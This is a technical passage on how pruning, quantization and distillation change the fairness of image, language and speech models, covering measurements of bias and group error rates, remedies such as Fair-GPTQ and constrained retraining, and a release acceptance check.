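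The main measure was bias amplification, which is how much a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. If women are 80% of the people wearing earrings in the test images but 85% of the people the network labels as wearing them, bias amplification is 0.05. As more of the network was pruned, bias amplification changed little up to about 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more steeply beyond that.

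The most heavily pruned networks also predicted the less common answer too seldom. At 99.5% sparsity, they predicted it 81% as often as it occurred, compared with 90% for unpruned networks. The share of uncertain predictions, those with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly doubled.

Pruning had very little effect on the bias of networks trained on a single attribute, but these networks were already about as biased before pruning as networks trained on all 40 attributes became at 99.5% sparsity. For the attribute "big nose", bias amplification between men and women was 0.11 in an unpruned network trained on that attribute alone and 0.03 in an unpruned network trained on all 40. A developer who measured only the change due to pruning would miss the bias in the single-attribute networks.

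Several differences may explain why these results look better than those of Hooker and colleagues. Iofinova and colleagues pruned globally instead of layer by layer and trained for longer, and they credit both choices for their higher accuracy. They also used a different measure, bias amplification, which can stay level while one group's false positives rise. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, but the later one shows that a network can lose 90% of its weights without becoming less accurate overall or noticeably more biased by one reasonable measure.

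The safe level depends on the network too. MobileNet, a network designed to be small, showed the same trends at slightly lower sparsities. Training settings may also matter, since high learning rates made networks easier to prune in experiments by Barsbey and colleagues. The level found for photographs may not hold for other kinds of data. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that even light pruning of the speech recogniser Whisper raised error rates only for Black speakers.

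### Signs that an example is at risk

A developer can find many of the vulnerable examples before pruning. Iofinova and colleagues found that images on which pruning changed the usual answer were much more likely than others to have uncertain predictions in the original network. The developer can run the original network once and flag every image with a predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.9, without needing group labels, then check who is in the flagged images.

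Bias before pruning is another warning sign. Differences between attributes in bias amplification before pruning explained about 73% of the differences in amplification at the highest sparsities, so attributes that start out biased deserve the closest checks. If group labels are available, low accuracy and large gradient norms before pruning also suggest risk, though the bound shows why they don't prove it.

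A method that takes more computation ranks every image by how much pruning changes the labels that a set of networks gives it. Hooker and colleagues count how many networks give each label before and after pruning, then add up the absolute differences. If all 30 unpruned networks label a woman as not blond but only 20 of 30 pruned ones do, the "not blond" count falls by 10 and the "blond" count rises by 10, so the score is 20. The majority label is still "not blond", so a list of images whose majority label changed would leave her out. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 94% over all images but 62% on the 10% of images with the highest scores.

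### Remedies that retrain the pruned network

Tran and colleagues propose training the network so that every group has the same average loss as the whole dataset. Equal losses tend to even out the gradients and eigenvalues in their bound, and calculating losses takes far less computation than calculating gradients and eigenvalues. The developer can apply the constraint before pruning, after pruning or both. In the experiment with age groups, applying it after pruning to 90% sparsity narrowed the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

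Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, object that equal loss ignores how well the original network served each group. They instead limit each group's excess loss of accuracy:

excess(a) = accuracy lost by group a − accuracy lost overall ≤ tolerance

If overall accuracy falls by 3 points and the tolerance is 2, no group may lose more than 5 points. During retraining, the method gives more weight to a group while that group's accuracy drop exceeds the limit. A single batch may contain very few examples from a small group, so the method estimates the group's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

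The table shows the largest excess loss of any group, in percentage points. Each group in UTKFace is a combination of race and sex, and each group in CIFAR-100 is one of the 100 classes in that set of small photographs.

| Data and sparsity | Images | Plain retraining | Equal loss | Limited excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 90% | training | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| UTKFace, 90% | new | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
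| UTKFace, 92.5% | training | 30.7 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | new | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | training | 3.0 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | new | 14.3 | 13.3 | 13.8 |

The limit worked very well on the training images but made little difference on new ones. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested, including their own, failed to remove the disparity on unseen data. A likely reason is that the pruned network can meet the limit by memorising the training images of a small group. A developer who checked the remedy only on training data would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

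Part of the excess loss on new CIFAR-100 images may be chance, because each class has only 100 test images. Suppose pruning changes whether the network is right on 20 of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the worst of 100 classes would appear to lose about 11 points even if pruning harmed none of them.

FairGRAPE, an earlier method, scores how important each weight is for each group before deciding which weights to remove. On race classification in FairFace at 99% sparsity, its largest excess loss on new images was 10.7 points, compared with 2.1 for plain retraining at the same overall accuracy. Hashemizadeh and colleagues took the FairGRAPE figures from its original paper because rerunning it required too much computation, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. *Model Compression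 Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) notes that a FairGRAPE network classified 80.3% of Black faces correctly but only 47.5% of Hispanic ones, and that the original network limits how fair its pruned version can be.

### Adjusting the outputs

One simpler remedy adjusts the prediction cutoffs without changing the pruned weights. Heavily pruned networks predict rare answers too seldom, so Iofinova and colleagues moved the cutoff for each attribute until the share of positive predictions matched the true share on validation data. This required no group labels and almost eliminated bias amplification at up to 90% sparsity.

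The other remedy replaces the pruned network's answers for the images that the unpruned network was least sure about. Using human labels for the most uncertain 5% reduced average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and using them for 10% reduced it by 35%. Using the unpruned network's answers instead also helped. This remedy suits a fixed collection of images whose corrected labels can be shipped with the network. A phone that processes new faces every day would have to send the uncertain ones to a person or a larger network, which gives up some of the savings from pruning.

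Paganini suggests considering fairness when choosing the pruning method. The developer first discards every network whose overall accuracy is too low, then every network that another one beats on both sparsity and the gap between classes. To choose among the rest, the developer decides how much sparsity to give up for a smaller gap. In an example with a 98% accuracy requirement, someone who valued fairness 100 times as much as sparsity would stop at about 68% sparsity.

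### Pruning to remove a bias

Pruning can also make a network less biased if it removes the parts that rely on a misleading feature. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) train an on-off switch for each filter or neuron and leave the original weights unchanged. They give extra weight to examples where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer, and penalise the network when a second classifier can recover that feature from the network's internal signals.

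They tested this on hair colour in CelebA, using test images in which gender did not predict hair colour. The original network was 76.5% accurate, and the pruned network was 89.7% accurate at about 68% sparsity. In a similar test on coloured digits, ordinary magnitude pruning never beat the original network. Most of the benefit in the digit test came from giving conflicting examples extra weight, which raised accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%. Adding the penalty raised it only to 96.1%.

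Even when pruning is meant to reduce bias, the results depend on how much is removed. On CelebA, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) found that its method worked best at 40% to 50% sparsity. Average accuracy hardly changed below 70% sparsity, but accuracy in the worst group varied more. *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) got the best balance of accuracy and fairness in a network that diagnoses skin diseases by removing 2% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, which would save very little computation.

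The method by De Moura Matos and colleagues normally needs a label for the misleading feature on every training image. When they guessed these labels from the mistakes of a network trained for one epoch, accuracy on CelebA still reached 87.5%. The method worked poorly when there were several misleading features at once. On digits with two background colours that both pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%, and further training of the pruned network raised it to 13.7%.

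## Compressing language and speech models

An uncompressed language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, too much for most phones and many graphics cards. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) shrank one such model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to 5.4 gigabytes by storing most weights with 4 bits instead of 16. This method, called quantization, is now the most common way to compress a finished language model. Developers also prune weights, or use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

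### Rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, and an 8-bit code has 256. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight by a step size s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. To use the weight, the computer multiplies the stored number by s.

The four weights in the pruning example are 0.9, −0.5, 0.08 and −0.06. If the 4-bit codes run from −7 to 7, the largest weight sets the step size at 0.9/7, or about 0.129. With 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, the step is about 0.007.

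| Original weight | 8-bit code and weight | 4-bit code and weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 127 → 0.900 | 7 → 0.900 |
| −0.500 | −71 → −0.503 | −4 → −0.514 |
| 0.080 | 11 → 0.078 | 1 → 0.129 |
| −0.060 | −8 → −0.057 | 0 → 0 |

Each weight changes by at most half a step, which is 0.0035 with 8 bits and 0.064 with 4 bits. The large weights hardly change, but in the 4-bit version one small weight grows by more than half and the other becomes zero.

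Compressed models often keep some parts at higher precision, so their average number of bits per weight can be higher than the number on the label. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files directly and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B used an average of 5.2 bits per weight, and a "2-bit" version used 2.8.

### How GPTQ, AWQ and SparseGPT choose what to preserve

Better methods try to preserve what each layer computes instead of the individual weights. They run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. GPTQ then looks for rounded weights W′ that keep the layer's output close to the original:

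minimise ‖WX − W′X‖²

GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to offset the error. Suppose the weights 0.08 and −0.06 always receive the same input, 1, so together they contribute 0.02. Rounding each one separately gives 0.129 + 0 = 0.129. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.129, then subtracts the error of 0.049 from the second, which becomes −0.109 and rounds to −0.129. The sum is then 0, which is much closer to 0.02, although the second weight ends up further from its original value than if it had been rounded separately.

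AWQ protects the weights that receive the largest inputs, because errors in those weights change the output most. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, a weight of 0.08 would normally round to 0.129, an error of 0.049. Doubled to 0.16, it still rounds to 0.129, but halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.064, which reduces the error to 0.016.

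SparseGPT applies GPTQ's idea to pruning. It sets some weights to zero and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. Wanda, a faster pruning method, makes no adjustments. It scores each weight by its size times the norm of the inputs it receives, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.08 with an input norm of 10 scores 0.8, so Wanda would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 1, which scores 0.5, before it.

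What these methods preserve therefore depends on the calibration data, often just 128 samples of general web text. In an experiment by von Rad and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 76.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning and 36.9% after SparseGPT had removed half its weights. When they calibrated with mathematics and science questions instead of web text, the pruned model solved 55%. The same change made no significant difference to quantized models. If the calibration text leaves out a dialect or language, a pruning method has no information about which weights that dialect or language needs, so adding text in it is worth testing.

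### What distillation copies

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). A common loss is

Σ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ),

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next word j. If the teacher gives "he" 70%, "she" 20% and "they" 10% after a sentence about an engineer, the loss is lowest when the student gives the same percentages. The student therefore learns the teacher's preferences among words, including stereotyped ones, and has no reason to correct them. It also learns them only on the text used for distillation, so it can differ from the teacher elsewhere.

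The student often starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher. Minitron, one of the methods that von Rad and colleagues tested, removes half of LLaMA-3.1-8B by making it shallower or narrower, then trains what is left to imitate the original. They estimate that this training took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, whereas GPTQ took ten minutes.

### Why unsure answers flip

Suppose the model uses the four weights in the example to compute a score, then gives answer A if the score is positive and answer B if it is negative. The table shows the scores for two questions, which produce different inputs to the weights.

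| | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 2, 0, −2 | 3, −1, 0, −2 |
| Original score | 0.020 | 3.320 |
| Score with 8-bit weights | 0.007 | 3.317 |
| Score with 4-bit weights | −0.129 | 3.214 |

Rounding to 4 bits lowers both scores by a similar amount, 0.15 and 0.11, but only the first answer flips from A to B.

Ferrara puts this in a formula. If the original score favours an answer by a margin m, and rounding shifts the score at random with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of a flip is

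Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed doubles σ, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes it 16 times as large. An answer with a margin of 16σ at 8 bits would practically never flip. At 4 bits its margin is only 1σ, and its chance of flipping is 16%.

Evidence from real models fits this account. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compares ten models with five compressed versions of each on 13 tests of social bias. It measures uncertainty by normalized entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when every answer is equally likely. For example, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% give 0.98, while 95%, 4% and 1% give 0.20. On most tests, compression flipped 10% to 20% of answers with an entropy above 0.66, but rarely flipped those below 0.33. When the researchers trained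 a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of flipping, although the training may have changed other things about the model too.

Compression can flip answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so flips may leave the average score unchanged. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

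### Stereotype scores are not error rates

Most studies of compressed language models measure stereotyping. A widely used test, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two people, one old and one young, was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. The bias score for these questions is

answers that fit the stereotype / all answers.

This score measures how a model treats the people it is asked about, which can change independently of its error rates for different groups of users. A speech recogniser might express no stereotypes and still get a third of the words wrong for speakers of one dialect, and a chatbot that stereotypes old people might answer old and young users' questions equally well.

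Stereotype scores can also improve because a model has become worse. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned LLaMA-2-13B with several methods and used classifiers to rate the text it generated. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity fell almost to zero because the model no longer produced language.

### Average scores that hide opposite shifts

Xu and colleagues also found that bias scores on BBQ could change greatly for particular groups while the average stayed stable. With LLaMA-2-13B, 8-bit quantization raised the bias score for age by 9.4 points but lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. With AWQ at 4 bits, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5. Neither pruning nor quantization affected the groups in a clear pattern, so the size of the change in the average did not help predict which group a method would affect.

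For each test and each characteristic, such as age or sex, Hua and colleagues randomly swapped original and quantized answers to see how much the bias score would vary by chance. Only 11.4% of the changes due to quantization were significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and those were about as likely to be improvements as deteriorations. But even where the average had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a test of word associations, and 21% flipped between biased and unbiased in a test of long conversations. The 21% figure is less certain because another AI model judged those conversations, and its judgements of what had changed were often wrong on two of the other open-ended tests.

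The flips affected groups differently. Averaged over all models, biased answers on BBQ fell by 1.1 points for questions about short people and rose by 1.6 points for questions about men. In the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. The largest single changes were a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 points for men, but these came from two different models and are the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably inflated them.

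Using 8 bits instead of 4 was the most reliable way to limit changes in bias. Round-to-nearest at 8 bits significantly changed 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% for GPTQ, 11% for AWQ and 12% for round-to-nearest, all at 4 bits. However, the result for age in LLaMA-2-13B shows that 8 bits do not guarantee stability for every group. Larger models were not consistently safer, and comparisons between original models did not carry over to their compressed versions. On the conversation test, Qwen 2.5 3B went from fifth least biased to least biased after 4-bit rounding.

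Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that pruning, like quantization, can shift stereotype scores in opposite directions for men and women. They tested three models with 11 compression methods, partly on WinoBias, which measures whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical gender. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3-bit quantization with OmniQuant raised the stereotype score by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women. Removing 15% of the layers raised the score by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women. The overall score hardly changed in either case.

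Some of their results for smaller categories are much larger but much less certain. Pruning raised one model's stereotype score for Down's syndrome by 37.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −17.3 to +74.4, so the result is compatible with no harm. The researchers picked this result out because it was extreme.

In the same study, compression did not always harm rare cases first. Wu and colleagues asked the models factual questions and sorted the facts by popularity. Mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, though some wrong answers became right. When they removed 5% of the layers, LLaMA got 19% of its previously correct answers about rare facts wrong, compared with 38% to 40% for more popular facts. The difference between rare and popular facts was less consistent on a second set of questions.

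One possible reason is that the original model got few rare facts right, and those may have been easy to guess from a name or other clue. Compressed models were still more accurate on popular facts than on rare ones.

### Pruning against quantization

Across these studies, quantization preserved accuracy better than pruning. Xu and colleagues found that pruned models behaved very differently from the original once 40% of the weights were removed, while quantized models stayed close to it at half or a quarter of the original size. Wu and colleagues found that pruning also changed the balance between popular and rare facts more than 4-bit quantization did.

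Findings on bias are less consistent. Rath and Maliakkal pruned three models with Wanda and asked each model roughly 12,000 BBQ questions five times. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely words or parts of words.

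| Model | Original | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% (8.9) | 6.5% (13.1) | 33.2% (67.7) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% (4.4) | 51.9% (4.5) | 40.5% (7.1) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% (4.4) | 14.4% (5.7) | 38.1% (19.4) |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's stereotyped answers almost doubled while its perplexity barely changed, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the increase. The researchers suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for fluent text and removes those that let the model express uncertainty. But at the same sparsity, the other two models' perplexity rose but their stereotyping did not. The Mistral result is good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but it is also the main evidence for the researchers' explanation.

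At 70% sparsity, pruned models gave stereotyped answers to 47% to 59% of the questions that had never received one before pruning. At 50% sparsity, the shares were 1%, 8% and 41%. Rath and Maliakkal argue that pruning is far riskier than quantization by comparing the 70% sparsity result with the 21% of flips in the quantization study, but the two figures aren't comparable. The pruning figure counts questions with at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts, while the quantization figure counts single answers that changed in either direction. A model that guessed at random among BBQ's three options would give at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts to 87% of the questions, and at 70% sparsity these models were not far from guessing.

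Quantization can produce new stereotypes as well. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Ferrara, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that 3-bit quantization led to stereotyped answers on 6% to 21% of the BBQ questions that the original models had answered without bias. That is within the range for 50% pruning.

Neither method is clearly fairer in the broadest comparison. Von Rad and colleagues combined several tests of stereotyping, disparagement and biased preferences into a score on which the original model gets 100.

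| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 85 | 58 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 71 | 67 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 68 | 103 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 77 | 72 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 70 | 67 |
| Distillation | 69 to 75 | 124 |

Wanda had the best fairness score in the table for LLaMA but the worst for Qwen, where distillation had the best. Across 17 combinations of model and method, fairness scores did not correlate significantly with how much general ability the model kept. Developers can't predict fairness from accuracy or the type of compression, so they have to measure it.

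Quantization is also usually the more practical choice because removing single weights may not make a model smaller or noticeably faster. It saved no storage and almost no time in tests by von Rad and colleagues, and no time in Rath and Maliakkal's tests on Apple computers, where the software did not skip the zeroed weights. Removing two of every four weights in a fixed pattern sped up LLaMA on chips designed for that pattern, but its accuracy fell much further.

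A developer with limited memory can also use a smaller model without compressing it. Xu and colleagues compared two models that need about the same memory, one with 13 billion weights at 8 bits and one with 7 billion at full precision. The larger model scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge (56.7% against 55.8%) and much higher on a test of common misconceptions (55.6% against 32.3%). The fair baseline for a compressed model's group results may therefore be the smaller model that the developer would otherwise use.

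### Open-ended answers

BBQ and WinoBias offer a fixed choice of answers, but most people use language models to write text. Ferrara compressed Qwen3.6-27B to about one bit per weight and compared its results on fixed-choice and open-ended tests. The compressed model still refused 98% of harmful requests and answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. But about a quarter of its answers to open-ended requests in eight languages contained a stereotype, according to a separate AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.

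It is unclear how much of this stereotyping came from compression. Claude's figures were nearly flat, at 23.8% for the 4-bit version, 26.7% for the 2-bit and 26.6% for the 1-bit, and they don't include the original model. The figure rose from 4.2% to 7.8% with a smaller judge from the same family as the model under test, but that judge missed most of what Claude flagged. On a second set of requests, Claude's figure rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, which is better evidence of harm from strong compression. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues also found mixed effects over 13 tests in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. Quantization could make models less toxic, and Ferrara summarises their other results as a slight rise in stereotyping when compression was strong.

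Letting the model reason before it answered roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen, according to the smaller judge, but made almost no difference in Gemma. Ferrara attributes the stable multiple-choice results to safety training, which directly trains models to refuse or choose unbiased answers and so gives those answers wide margins. Few developers specifically train a model to avoid unprompted stereotypes in essays, so the margin there is narrow. The flat results from Claude fit the idea that open-ended answers are a weakness, but not the prediction that these answers get steadily worse as precision falls.

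### Speech recognition by group

Speech recognition allows a direct comparison of errors across groups, because a transcript is right or wrong whatever the speech is about. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* studies a system in which Whisper's encoder turns audio into numbers, and a small network called a projector converts them for a language model, which writes the text. The researchers removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the projector after each cut. They trained on 100 hours of English from Common Voice and tested on Fair-Speech, a separate dataset that records speakers' ethnicity, gender, age and social class.

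The table gives word error rates for the largest encoder, which has 32 layers.

| Group | Recordings | Full encoder | 2 layers removed | 4 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian | 969 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 17.8% | 31.4% |
| Asian | 3,854 | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| Hispanic | 2,811 | 20.0% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| White | 5,619 | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 4,616 | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 33.5% |
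| Middle Eastern and North African | 749 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 37.3% |
| Black | 7,799 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 51.0% |
| Everyone | 26,417 | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 37.6% |

The first cut to the speech model's layers lowered the overall error rate by half a point but raised the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points, the only significant increase for any group. With eight layers removed, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 points to 24.5.

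The pattern is different in relative terms. Removing eight layers multiplied the error rate by 1.87 for Black speakers and by 1.93 for Asian speakers, and the largest relative increase was among Native Hawaiian speakers, who had started with the lowest rate. Where the rate was already high, nearly doubling it left a system that gets every second word wrong.

The 0.9-point rise after the first cut is the weaker finding. Its p-value of 0.009 comes from resampling the recordings, which does not capture differences between training runs. Every system was trained with a single seed, and in the speech experiments by Ginjala and colleagues, the seed explained most of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups. A second run might therefore not show the same rise. The wider gap after deeper cuts is harder to attribute to the seed, because it grew at every step.

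Other groups and datasets gave different patterns. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men worse off. The age gap narrowed because the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error rate, had the smallest increase. In the two smaller encoders, the first cut raised the overall error rate by 2.3 and 10.8 points. On English Common Voice recordings, removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for American accents and from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents. This widened the gap by 2.3 points, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed.

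Retraining with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model and leaves its original weights alone, helped every group, but not equally. With eight layers removed, it lowered the overall error rate from 37.6% to 33.0% but raised the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates from about 1.9 to 2.2. This ratio was higher with LoRA however many layers were removed, including none. With ten layers removed, LoRA lowered the error rate by 8.0 percentage points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. The LoRA systems also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so some of the effect may come from longer training. The extra training used the same recordings as before, and a developer who wants to help a particular group would probably need more speech from that group.

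### Losses in other dialects and languages

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on tweets and books in African American English and in standard English. LLaMA-2-13B predicted standard English better before compression, and neither pruning nor quantization narrowed the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. The two sets of texts differ in more than dialect, so part of the original gap may have other causes.

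Quantization may also harm performance more in languages other than English. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) cites 2024 work by Marchisio and colleagues in which the harm was greatest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The results of von Rad and colleagues allow a rough check, because they gave each model a knowledge test in English and a related test in 14 languages. The table shows the points of accuracy lost on each test, with the second averaged over the 14 languages.

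| Method | LLaMA, English | LLaMA, 14 languages | Qwen, English | Qwen, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 13.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 20.8 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width, Low-Rank Clone) | 3.4 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

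GPTQ most clearly shows that an English test can miss damage from compression. LLaMA quantized with GPTQ did as well as the original on the English test but lost 6.7 points across the 14 languages. Distillation also lowered LLaMA's score about four times as much on the multilingual test as on the English one. For Qwen, the differences between the two tests were small.

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression in general favours English. For pruning, their figures don't support this well, since the pruned LLaMA lost more on the English test. The two tests use different questions, so small differences between columns mean little. Von Rad and colleagues based their conclusion partly on a multilingual score in which half the weight goes to BBQ, a test of bias in English. They also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data, where the explanation based on rare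 examples would predict it.

A developer who serves several languages should therefore test the compressed model in each one, ideally with open-ended questions as well. Ferrara cites a 2026 study by Al Hakim and colleagues in which quantization also harmed fairness and safety most in languages other than English.

### Adding a fairness term to the rounding

Proskurina and colleagues change GPTQ so that it reduces bias while it rounds. Fair-GPTQ calibrates on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts it, such as "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". With X₀ and X₁ for the inputs from the two sentences, it looks for the rounded weights W′ that minimise

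‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α · ‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖².

The first two terms keep each layer's output close to the original, as in standard GPTQ. The third penalises any difference between the outputs for the two sentences, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

A single weight shows the effect. Suppose w is 0.6 and the paired sentences send it inputs of 2 and 1. Without rounding, the sum is lowest at

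w′ = 5w/(5 + α),

where 5 is 2² + 1². With α = 0 the weight stays at 0.6, and with α = 1 it shrinks to 0.5. The method makes this kind of correction first, then rounds the weights column by column and spreads the errors as GPTQ does. It can therefore make a model less biased than the original, which ordinary GPTQ does not attempt.

Fair-GPTQ made several models less unfair than their uncompressed versions while keeping the memory and speed benefits of 4-bit weights. It retained at least 90% of the original accuracy on general tests. At 90%, a model that had answered 70% of questions correctly would answer 63%, a much larger drop than the one or two points often lost with ordinary 4-bit quantization. The result also depends on α and on which layers the method changes, so a developer has to tune both.

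The added term does not distinguish unfair differences between the sentences from other differences, so it also shrinks weights that help the model track whether a story is about a man or a woman. The sentence pairs come from stereotype benchmarks, so improvements on similar tests may overstate the benefit elsewhere. SparseGPT minimises the same kind of output error, so the term could also be added to pruning.

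Fair-GPTQ's objective targets stereotypes and would not help a group whose speech or language the compressed model processes less accurately. To help such a group, a developer could calibrate on its text and give that text extra weight in GPTQ's ordinary objective. The gains from calibrating pruned models on mathematics suggest this could work for pruning. Calibrating on mathematics did little for quantized models, however, so keeping 8 bits is the safer choice for them.

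## Testing the released model, and what has been found in models in use

A model often changes several times between training and release, as the one in Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard did. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on web text and tweets, then fine-tuned it with differential privacy on what users had typed. They stored each parameter in a single byte, shrinking the model to about 6 megabytes, and converted it to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. The keyboard combines this model's predictions with those of a second model that adapts to each user. A fairness test run straight after fine-tuning would therefore have examined a different model from the one people typed with.

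Developers should test the exact version they ship, inside the app and on the devices people will use. In SwiftKey's offline tests, the new model clearly beat the old one, but most of that advantage disappeared in live use. Abouelenin and colleagues explain that once the personal model has learned a user's habits, it overrides the improvement. A loss for one group could disappear in the same way, or appear only in the finished product.

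Some products also contain more than one version of a model. Apple describes a 20-billion-parameter model for its newest devices that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the task. Testing dictation with 1 billion active parameters is little guide to how a feature that uses 4 billion will perform.

### An acceptance check for several changes at once

A developer who makes several changes needs a limit on what each change may cost a group and another on the total. Otherwise, a series of small losses can add up to a large one. The check could work as follows:

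1. Save the model before the first change and after every later one.
2. Before testing, set the largest cost to any group that is acceptable at one stage and in total, and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group.
3. Run all the saved versions on the same test items and make a paired comparison for each group.
4. Run the final version through the finished app, including on the weakest device it supports.
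5. Release the model only if every group's cost is below the limits even at the upper end of its margin of error.

Suppose the developer lets results worsen by at most 2.5 points per stage and 4 points in total. The figures below are invented and omit margins of error for simplicity.

| Version | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Cost to minority at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 86.0% | – |
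| With private training | 93.2% | 83.8% | 2.2 points |
| With 4-bit weights added | 92.8% | 81.9% | 1.9 points |
| Converted and installed in the app | 92.7% | 80.6% | 1.3 points |

Every stage passes, but the minority has lost 5.4 points in total and the majority only 1.3, so the model fails.

To find out whether two changes make each other worse, the developer needs a fourth kind of model, one that is compressed but not private. For group k,

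interaction(k) = cost of both changes − cost of privacy alone − cost of compression alone.

If 4-bit weights raise the minority's error rate by only 0.8 points in the non-private model, the interaction is 4.1 − 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.1 points. Compression then adds 1.9 points in the private model, more than twice as much as in the non-private one, so testing compression only on the non-private model would have underestimated its effect on the private one.

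The fifth step requires a fairly large test set. Suppose a group's true total loss of accuracy is 2 points, the limit is 4 points, and the changes flip 5% of the group's answers. With a one-sided 95% margin of error, the developer needs about 770 test items from that group for an 80% chance of passing. With fewer items, a model within the limit will often fail because the margin is too wide. The developer should then record the result as undetermined and collect more data.

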